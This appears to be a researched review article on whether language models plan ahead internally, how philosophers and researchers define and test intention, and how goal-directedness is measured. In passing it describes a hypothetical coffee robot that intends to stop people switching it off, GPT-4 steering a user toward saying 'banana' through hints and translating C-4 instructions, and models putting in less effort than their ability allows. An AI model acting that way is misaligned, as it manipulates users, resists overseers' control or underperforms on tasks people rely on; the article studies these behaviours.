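A probe trained on a network's internal activity can sometimes predict words the model hasn't written yet. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why this is weak evidence of planning. Suppose a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. At 10, a probe could easily predict the 20 that comes five numbers later, even though the model only has to add 2 each time. The same objection applies to studies that read the topic of a passage from the network before the model starts writing it.

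Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for latent planning:

1. The network contains a representation of a later word or idea, and this causes the model to write that word or idea.
2. The same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

They call these forward and backward planning. A model can plan forward without planning backward. When it reads "The capital of Texas", it may already have a representation of Austin, and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written the word in between, "is", whatever the capital was.

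### Computing ahead on purpose or by accident

In an earlier study, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations for why activity at one token is useful for later ones. The network may calculate something now only because it will help later, which they call pre-caching. Or the calculations that help with the next token may happen to help with later ones too, which they call breadcrumbs.

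In normal training, a mistake on a later token can change how the network processes earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence, so the network learned to process each token only to predict the next one. These "myopic" models could still use activity from earlier tokens, but they were never trained to prepare it for later use. If they do as well as normal models, the "breadcrumbs" explanation is sufficient, meaning that the information computed to predict the next token is also enough to help predict later ones.

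The researchers first built a task that rewards preparation. The model receives a series of random numbers and usually only has to repeat the latest one, but occasionally it has to add up the values of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. This is hard for a tiny network to do all at once, but easy if it has already calculated and stored one value at each step. The normally trained network learned to calculate and store these values in advance, even when it needed the sum only 1% of the time. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering 0.

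Ordinary text gave a different result. The researchers trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The normal version had a prediction error of 3.28 and the myopic version 3.40, while a version that couldn't look back at earlier tokens had an error of 5.33. Breadcrumbs therefore provided most of the benefit of looking back. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion weights, so larger models seem to prepare more.

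This shows that next-token training can teach a network to work ahead, but not that the network has selected a particular later word. Researchers have to look at specific words to test for that.

### Ways of changing a network's activity

Individual numbers in the network's activity are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated things. Some researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to break the activity down into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or the end of a line of poetry.

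Like a successful probe, a "rabbit" feature that appears before the word "rabbit" may play no part in producing it. Researchers therefore intervene in one of three ways:

- In ablation, they switch part of the activity off, for example by setting a feature to zero.
- In steering, they push the activity in a chosen direction. They might strengthen a feature, or add the average difference between lines ending in words like "pain" and lines ending in words like "sick".
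- In patching, they copy activity from one run into another, for example from a poem whose first line ends in "fear" into one whose first line ends in "fright".

Researchers then let the model continue and compare the result with what it would otherwise have written. All these methods can give misleading results, because a strong intervention may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, and ablating the wrong feature may have no effect even though a plan exists.

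### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known experiment appears in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line-break token, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end.

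When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" would make no sense before "habit". The researchers traced part of the mechanism and found that the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable.

The researchers could also replace the planned word with one from outside the poem. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model originally wrote about "the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it includes a meadow for "green" to describe.

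In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token of the prompt in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. That word comes several words after the line break, so the injected feature seems to do more than make "green" more likely as the very next word.

These results meet both conditions, at least for some poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed such features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. The researchers also present the experiments as selected examples, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat them on the same model.

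### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for signs of planning in five open models from the Qwen3 family, which have from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. Their simplest test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but to choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun it hasn't written yet.

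The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models could work out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog", failing to match the verb to the number that came after it.

In the successful cases, the researchers found features for "accountant" at the last word of the prompt. Ablating these features made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", boosting the features to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely, and boosting random features didn't. Neither change made much difference when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and needs no planning.

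The "accountant" feature seems to work mainly by activating other features that promote "an". When the researchers boosted it while freezing all the others, its effect on "an" largely disappeared. This is evidence against the possibility that the feature just happens to push directly towards "an", as it does towards words about money.

Another objection is that the network may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where the single-word explanation is much less plausible. Even so, the model is only choosing a word to fit one that comes shortly after it.

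### Rhymes chosen early, lines rarely fitted to them

Couplets require a model to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines, and the largest completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. The features suggest that the model starts the second line with little planning. As the end of that line approaches, features that detect this appear to cause the network to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

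The researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and injected features for a different one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so activity at the end of the first line affected a word written much later. The words in between often changed too, but not necessarily to suit the new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the words written under steering made the new rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from the new line and from the original line, then had the steered model finish both. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in either case, so the words written under steering hadn't helped. The researchers conclude that Qwen3 models plan forward in couplets but hardly plan backward.

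In a few couplets, however, the largest model had a feature for the exact rhyming word slightly before it was due, usually when the word needed a short lead-in, such as "in the" before "night". When the researchers injected features like this into children's stories, the larger models sometimes produced the whole phrase. This looks like planning over a few words rather than a whole line.

### Twenty-three planners or one?

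Two other studies appear to disagree. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and concluded that implicit planning, its term for latent planning, is universal. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models with up to 70 billion weights and found what it calls a "causally active planning site" at the line break in only one of them, Gemma 3 27B.

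Ma and Rui first used probes, which could predict the coming rhyme well at the line break, especially in larger models. In ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words, so the success with rhymes was not something that would occur with just any text.

Next, the researchers patched in activity from a poem whose first line ended in a different rhyme. For example, when the original line ended in "fright" and the other poem's line ended in "fear", the model could end the couplet with "appear". The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when the researchers replaced the activity at every layer.

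| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the first three models, a probe could find the rhyme at the line break, but changing the activity there made almost no difference. The models must have been using information from somewhere else.

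In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves to the line break about halfway through the network's layers. Ma and Rui traced most of this movement to five attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used only five pairs of poems, so the percentages are rough, but the small sample can't explain a difference as large as 67% versus 2%.

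Maar and colleagues used steering instead of patching, but this explains little of the disagreement, because Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they repeated their test with steering on the largest model from each family. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in the versions of Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2 9B. So the two studies mostly agree about what happens at the line break.

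Maar and colleagues found that every model they studied responded to steering at the last word of the first line, and they count this as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui instead treat the same kind of response as a sign that the model is still relying on the original rhyme word.

I think Ma and Rui are right that this response alone isn't evidence of a plan. Replacing the activity for "fright" with the activity for "fear" is much like changing the word in the poem. A model that improvised its line and looked back for a rhyme at the last moment would respond the same way. But the lack of an effect at the line break doesn't rule out a plan either, because the network could store one at the last word and use it while writing the next line.

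The second condition is therefore more informative, but Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed. Maar and colleagues did test whether the rest of the line led up to the rhyme, by taking the second line out of the poem, deleting its last word and asking the model to complete it. Without the first line, only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme.

One test line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If a model fills in the missing last word with "trick" or a rhyme for it more often than chance would predict, the earlier words must favour that rhyme. This happened in every model. The earlier words in steered lines also favoured the new rhyme, at about the same rate as those in unsteered lines favoured the original one. A shared topic can't easily explain this, because the first line had not changed.

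Hanna and Ameisen also tested Qwen3 models but found little backward planning. During their test, the first line was still present and the researchers were still steering the model towards the new rhyme. These influences may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme whatever words led up to it, which would hide a small effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test was probably more sensitive.

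It doesn't show how early the model starts fitting the line to the rhyme, though. In one steered poem, the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" strongly suggest "light", but a model could have started the line without planning a rhyme and settled on "light" only after writing "above". Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carried much of the information about the rhyme. These heads usually affected the choice of words only towards the end of the line, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's account of models looking back as the end approaches.

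The three studies most plausibly show that many open models select a rhyme shortly before producing it and fit a few words to it. Evidence that an open model plans a whole line from the start is much weaker.

Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the end of a question changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Steering can strengthen a connection that is normally too weak to affect the output, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that small Qwen3 models always chose "a". Steering can therefore show that a mechanism exists without showing that the model relies on it.

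### Repeating the line-break experiment in small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the line-break result from Claude 3.5 Haiku in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. The study first used prompts that stopped just before the rhyme. Injecting a word's feature affected the rhyme only when done at the very end of the prompt, and changing the line break had no effect.

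Prompts like these leave the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin then stopped the prompt at the line break and let the model write the whole next line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injection changed the next word but not the rhyme. The injected word came first in the line in 703 out of 720 attempts. One line that was supposed to end with "around" or a rhyme for it came out as "Around the beach he soon found out".

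Jacopin may have used the wrong features, since he chose them because they tend to promote particular words. Patching avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on features. Jacopin took two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line and copied all the activity at the line break from one to the other. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

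Jacopin concludes that the Haiku result was "not recovered" in these models, rather than refuted. This seems right, because Haiku is far larger than these models, and even Gemma 3 12B showed no effect at the line break in Ma and Rui's study.

The study also shows that steering results can depend heavily on small choices. In one model, replacing one injected feature with another raised the measured effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. Even then, the target word's probability was below 1%, so a feature with a large measured effect may not visibly change what a model writes.

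### How far ahead, and how many options?

How far ahead a model plans can depend on the task as well as the model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which finished it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their criteria for planning. Features for "habit" had an effect only just before the model wrote the word, so it apparently improvised.

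The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort pairs of items by the second item in each pair. The Python code includes "key=lambda x: x[1]", in which the 1 refers to the second item because Python counts from 0. A feature for this "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, the "1" never appeared, and the program failed its test.

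This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since the comma is there so that the instruction ending in "1" can follow. But the phrase is very common in Python, so the network may have learned it as a unit, like "in the night". In other tasks, and sometimes within the same program, the model switched between planning and improvising.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared horizons without looking for particular words. They compressed large blocks of a network's activity into codes from a small set, then measured how much the code for the activity before an answer revealed about the code for the activity during it. This quantity is called mutual information:

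I(A; B) = the sum, over all pairs of codes a and b, of P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The mutual information is zero if the two codes are unrelated. If it stays high for parts of the answer many tokens away, the early activity contains information about those parts.

On an artificial grammar, where each token depends mostly on its neighbours, the information was concentrated near the next token. In path-finding tasks, it extended further ahead. Training the models to predict several tokens at once slightly reduced their focus on the next token. This fits the results on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, where the same training change sometimes helped.

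The researchers also found that models keep information about correct answers they don't give. If two routes lead to a destination, for instance, the model's internal activity may contain information about both, even though it writes only one. Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" features are a similar case, with the additional evidence that suppressing one led the model to use the other.

Mutual information has the same weakness as a probe, because a model counting 0, 2, 4 could score highly on it without planning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues accept that it doesn't measure planning directly and use it only to compare tasks and models.

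### Small models and short plans

The models in the causal experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and all except Haiku had at most 70 billion parameters. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came on average about eight tokens after the line break. The far longer plans in the previous section came from models that could write out their reasoning, and the experiments here don't show that a network can hold a plan that long internally.

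Larger models may well plan further ahead. Within the Qwen3 family, both kinds of planning improved with size, and forward planning developed first. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so a network picks it up only after easier ways of improving its predictions. Ordinary pre-training may also do little to encourage backward planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning might encourage planning because the model has to continue from what it wrote, but none of these studies tested that idea.

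There is some evidence of planning in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns internal activity into an English description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. When applied to Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet, the method produced a description of a plan to end with "rabbit" before the model had written the word.

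This method is closer to a probe that reports in words than to an ablation. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and in one case a description included a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. The carrot couplet had also been online for over a year by then, so a newer model could have memorized a line ending in "rabbit". To show that Opus 4.6 was planning, researchers would have to remove "rabbit" from its activity at the line break and see whether it wrote a different line, preferably in a new poem.

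## Testing for intention by changing the situation

A model that plans ahead, whether in its written output or its internal computation, doesn't necessarily intend anything. To test for intention, researchers need to define it by how a system with an intention would behave differently from one without it. Philosophers have worked on such definitions for decades, and some of their ideas have led to a test that researchers can run by adding a sentence to a language model's prompt.

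### What philosophers ask of an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) separates three uses of the idea. People can have an intention for the future, such as visiting the zoo next Thursday, before doing anything about it. They can also act with a certain intention, as when Anna walks to the station to catch a train. Finally, they can do something intentionally, which doesn't always mean they intended it. In the encyclopedia's example, a man pumps water into a house for pay and carries on after realizing the water is poisoned. He poisons the people inside intentionally, although he neither wants nor intends to harm them.

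Michael Bratman's account is mainly about intentions for the future. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats an intention as more than a strong desire, as a commitment that people tend to keep without reconsidering. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) says that plans settle practical questions, raise new ones about means, and rule out some of the possible answers. Once Anna has settled on visiting her sister on Saturday, she stops asking whether to go and starts asking how. She also ignores any train that would make her miss something else she intends to do.

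Commitments like this are useful because thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that the longer an agent spends working out the best action, the more likely the world is to change and make its assumptions wrong. But the conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that research on reinforcement learning casts doubt on Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it moves a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

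In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque turned Bratman's ideas into formal rules for artificial agents. They describe commitment in terms of when an agent may drop a goal. In the strictest version, as Rao and Georgeff summarize it in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), the agent keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. In a less strict version, the agent may also drop the goal when the reason for it disappears.

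If Anna's sister turns up at her door on Saturday morning, Anna no longer has any reason to go to the station. This suggests that an observer can look for an intention by bringing about the supposed goal another way and seeing whether the agent stops.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define the intention with which an agent acts, rather than intentions for the future. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

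In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, though he foresaw it. This doesn't excuse him, and some legal definitions of intent include side effects that are almost certain.

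The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that fetches coffee may have to get beans, stop people from switching it off and operate the espresso machine. The robot could skip getting the beans if they were already there, so it intended to get them.

Ward and colleagues adapted their definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In the original definition, an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that what an agent intends can depend on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a second job that pays the same but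 would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

Whether someone intended an outcome can also depend on how we divide up events. In one version of the trolley problem, a man diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one person will stop it before it reaches five others. If we treat the collision and the death as separate events, he intended the collision but not the death, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If we treat them as a single event, he intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right way to describe a case.

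### Acting for several reasons

The simple definition fails when someone acts for several reasons. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She wouldn't donate for any one of these benefits alone.

Suppose each benefit is worth 5 units to her and the donation costs her 6, so donating is worth 15 − 6 = 9. If she could get the tax deduction without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 5, so she would still donate. By the simple definition, she therefore didn't intend to get the deduction. The same reasoning applies to the other two benefits, so she would have donated without intending any of them.

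The refined definition lets us guarantee a group of outcomes together. Any two of Alice's three benefits are together worth 10, so if she were guaranteed both without donating, she would rather keep her money. Each benefit belongs to a group like this, so she intended all three.

The group must contain nothing unnecessary, or it could include side effects. For example, donating also signs Alice up for the charity's newsletter. Any group that works when it includes the newsletter works just as well without it, so she didn't intend to get the newsletter.

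### Chance, and a recommender program

An agent can also get what it wants by luck. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure a submarine into a minefield. If the signals fail but the submarine enters the minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that outcome. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee an outcome only in particular circumstances, and again include no more of these than necessary.

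They illustrate this with a program that recommends videos. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama. Users watch videos that match their taste, and everyone watches addictive content. The program gets a reward of 1 when a user watches and 0 otherwise. Suppose it shows everyone addictive content, and we want to know whether it intended to make people watch. The table compares that choice with showing everyone comedy.

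| Policy | Comedy lovers | Drama lovers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive content for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comedy for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Comedy for everyone, with drama lovers certain to watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program intended an outcome if:

average from the actual policy ≤ average from the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

Showing everyone comedy earns 0.5 if drama lovers aren't guaranteed to watch. If they are guaranteed to watch, it earns 1, the same as addictive content. The program that chose addictive content therefore intended to make drama lovers watch. Under this comparison, it didn't intend to make comedy lovers watch, because they would have watched under either policy. If we instead compare addictive content with showing everyone drama, the program intended to make comedy lovers watch, but not drama lovers.

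The program could also have shown each user what they like, which earns 1 with no guarantee. If this were the only alternative we considered, we would find that the program didn't intend to make anyone watch, since it had an equally good option from the start. As with the two jobs, the answer depends on which alternatives we consider.

Suppose that users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which earns the program even more than ordinary watching. The program can't cause this, so under Ward and colleagues' definition, it doesn't intend for this to happen. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends the best of the outcomes it considers possible. The program would then intend users to watch only when they fall asleep, which is clearly wrong. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition, agents can intentionally cause only outcomes they believe they can influence.

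### Doing without the agent's beliefs

An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle but is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wants his uncle dead but doesn't intend to kill him in this way, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is.

It is hard to find out what a language model believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. Researchers observe what a system does, then change its situation so that a certain outcome will happen whatever the system does, and observe it again. If the system acts differently, it intended that outcome.

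The two versions don't always agree, but Ward and colleagues prove that they do when the agent meets two conditions:

- It always chooses the best available policy, however the researchers change its situation.
- It sticks to its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

An agent that meets the first condition never switches to a worse policy. If it changes its behaviour when researchers guarantee an outcome, the new policy must therefore be at least as good as the old one, as the original definition requires. The second condition deals with ties. If Bob were certain to get the insurance money and didn't care about the fire, he might still burn down the garage out of habit, and an observer would then miss his intention to get the money.

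The behavioural version can also show that an agent lacks an intention we might have expected. Researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin that is normally at the far end of each level. When they put the coin in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level anyway, so getting the coin was not enough of a reason, by itself, for what it did. Another program, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it. To find out whether getting the coin was one of several reasons, researchers would have to guarantee every possible group of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is not feasible.

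### Four cases with GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a model from 2023. They argued that GPT-4 roughly meets the conditions of the theorem because it adapts well to many tasks, though they also said it was unclear how far this is true of language models. They counted any difference in the meaning of the model's response as a change of behaviour.

In the first case, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told them to chew an aspirin unless they were allergic. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

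In the second case, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess. When the user's original question already suggested a banana, GPT-4 simply agreed. When the question suggested an apple instead, GPT-4 called it a good choice but still hinted at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. The apple is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't just responding to the mention of a fruit.

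The third case added an intermediate step. The researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. When the user replied "monkey", it moved on to getting them to say "banana". GPT-4 seems to have intended the first step as a means to the second, but the evidence is weaker than in the second case because the researchers didn't compare this with a conversation in which the user had already said "monkey" at the start.

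In the fourth case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text with instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, and GPT-4 did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so by the behavioural definition it had intended to teach the user how to make C-4.

This is almost certainly wrong. The added sentence was meant only to guarantee an outcome, but it also mentioned C-4 in plain English. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until then, just as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. If so, it refused because the added sentence revealed what the text was about.

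Ward and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 may instead have recognized the instructions from the start and put being helpful first, until the explicit mention of C-4 made avoiding harm more important. If so, it may have intended to teach the user after all. But the refusal still wouldn't be evidence of this, because the added sentence would have changed GPT-4's priorities as well as guaranteeing the outcome.

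These cases illustrate a method rather than measure how often GPT-4 has particular intentions. Answers vary from run to run, so a proper experiment would repeat each conversation many times. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its answers are a poor guide to what current models would do.

### Would a thermostat pass?

A thermostat stops heating if sunshine keeps the room at 20 degrees, so by the behavioural definition, it intends the room to be at 20 degrees. A chatbot could also pass the ambulance test just by having learned which advice usually goes with which situation.

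Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, but they say it is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as a rational agent. The thermostat responds to one kind of change in one way, whereas GPT-4 found an indirect route to "banana" when the researchers told it that the direct one wouldn't work. A good test would therefore make many changes to the situation and check that the system responds to those that affect the supposed goal and ignores the rest.

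Another reply is to treat intention as a matter of degree. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for agents whose actions have uncertain results, partly to help decide who or what is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. Neither reply settles the separate dispute over whether passing such a test shows that a system has a mental state.

The test also leaves out much of what Bratman means by a commitment. Two agents might both try to book a flight, one by settling on an airline and then working out the details, and the other by comparing every airline again before each step. If someone else books the flight, both agents will stop, so both intended to get it booked. To tell them apart, researchers could offer a slightly better flight halfway through. The committed agent would often carry on with its original choice, while the other would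 switch.

### Separating the guarantee from the words

The C-4 case shows a general problem with testing language models through their prompts. A true intervention would set only the outcome in question, but a sentence added to the prompt may also reveal facts about the user, change the topic or suggest what kind of answer the user wants.

Researchers can address some of this by adding control sentences. In the C-4 case, they could replace "I already know how to make C-4" with "This text is about C-4", which gives the topic but not what the user knows. If GPT-4 also refused then, the user's knowledge would not explain the refusal. In the ambulance case, the user could say that an ambulance had come for a neighbour last week. If GPT-4 still advised calling for help, we could be more confident that it had responded to help being on its way rather than to the word "ambulance".

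With an agent, researchers can often change the situation, as they did by moving the coin in CoinRun. For example, if an agent's task is to produce a report, researchers could put a finished report in its folder and let the agent find it. This avoids adding an odd sentence to the agent's instructions, but the agent could still infer other things from the file, such as that a colleague is working on the same task.

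### Behaviour that fits several explanations

Even a careful experiment covers only some of the situations a system might face. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that this can leave important questions unanswered, even for an ideal agent with a known goal. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works on ordinary patients. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. The table shows how often each treatment would succeed under two causal models the AI might have.

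| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI chooses treatment B for ordinary patients with either model. For patients on the second drug, it would choose B if it had the first model and A if it had the second. Nobody could predict its choice for these patients from its choices for ordinary patients, however many they observed.

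Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Suppose a system's decision is fair if the system expects the same result for a person as it would have expected had that person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with the system believing that its decisions are fair in this sense, so we could never conclude from its behaviour that it intended to be unfair. If the system has learned a goal that differs from the one its developers measured, observers can't even infer what it will do in a new situation unless they can assume something about how the two goals are related.

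Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the problem of how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. GPT-4 may have been trying to make the user say "banana", name the fruit in any language, or finish the game. The apple test rules out the goal of making the user name any fruit at all, but not these three. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, also ask when two descriptions of a goal capture the same behaviour.

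Goals are even harder to infer from behavior when other agents are involved. If two mice are competing for cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bad at picking up the scent or may be trying to mislead its rival. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one only shows how well a particular formal model fits the system.

They doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, which are far more complex and which researchers usually study through their internal activity rather than their weights.

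One reply to all these objections is that researchers can keep changing the situation. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in more environments can narrow down what it might do in a new one. In the medical example, a single trial with patients on the second drug would show which treatment the AI prefers for them. Researchers could also test the rival descriptions of GPT-4's goal by having the user say "plátano", a Spanish word for banana, and seeing whether GPT-4 keeps hinting. No set of tests would rule out every alternative, but the same is true when we explain what people do. We can still predict that a commuter will stay at home during a rail strike without knowing exactly what they want from their job.

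There is also some evidence that this kind of explanation is useful for language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that beliefs inferred from the answers of highly capable models helped predict their responses to new prompts. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. But they would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, where researchers could see how persistently an agent behaves over time without first defining its goal.

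## Whether models pursue and keep a goal

An agent can pursue the right goal carelessly, or work hard but gradually drift toward a different goal. Researchers have measured both, mostly in small simulated worlds where a program can check which actions serve the goal. They have also looked for goals that nobody gave the model, by having it choose between outcomes or tasks.

### Effort as distinct from ability

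A student who scores 60% on an exam may have known only that much or may have stopped trying. To separate the two in language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first tested how well a model could do each part of a task by itself. They then compared its result on the whole task with the result it would have got by using those abilities in full:

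goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 18 cm if it used all its ability. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less able model that could reach only 17 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

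Finding out what the model could have done is difficult. In the real version of this task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure any block as often as it liked, but a typical reading was off by about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers from a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of those towers is the height the model should reach if it measures as carefully during the full task as it did when measuring was its only task.

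Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a building task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. The researchers tested whether the longer text of the full task explained the drop and found that it didn't.

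In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The hardest versions replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1 overall but seemed to score slightly lower when they had to measure the blocks themselves. GPT-4o could build any specified towers almost perfectly but did no better than the others when it also had to decide which towers to build, so its score was lower.

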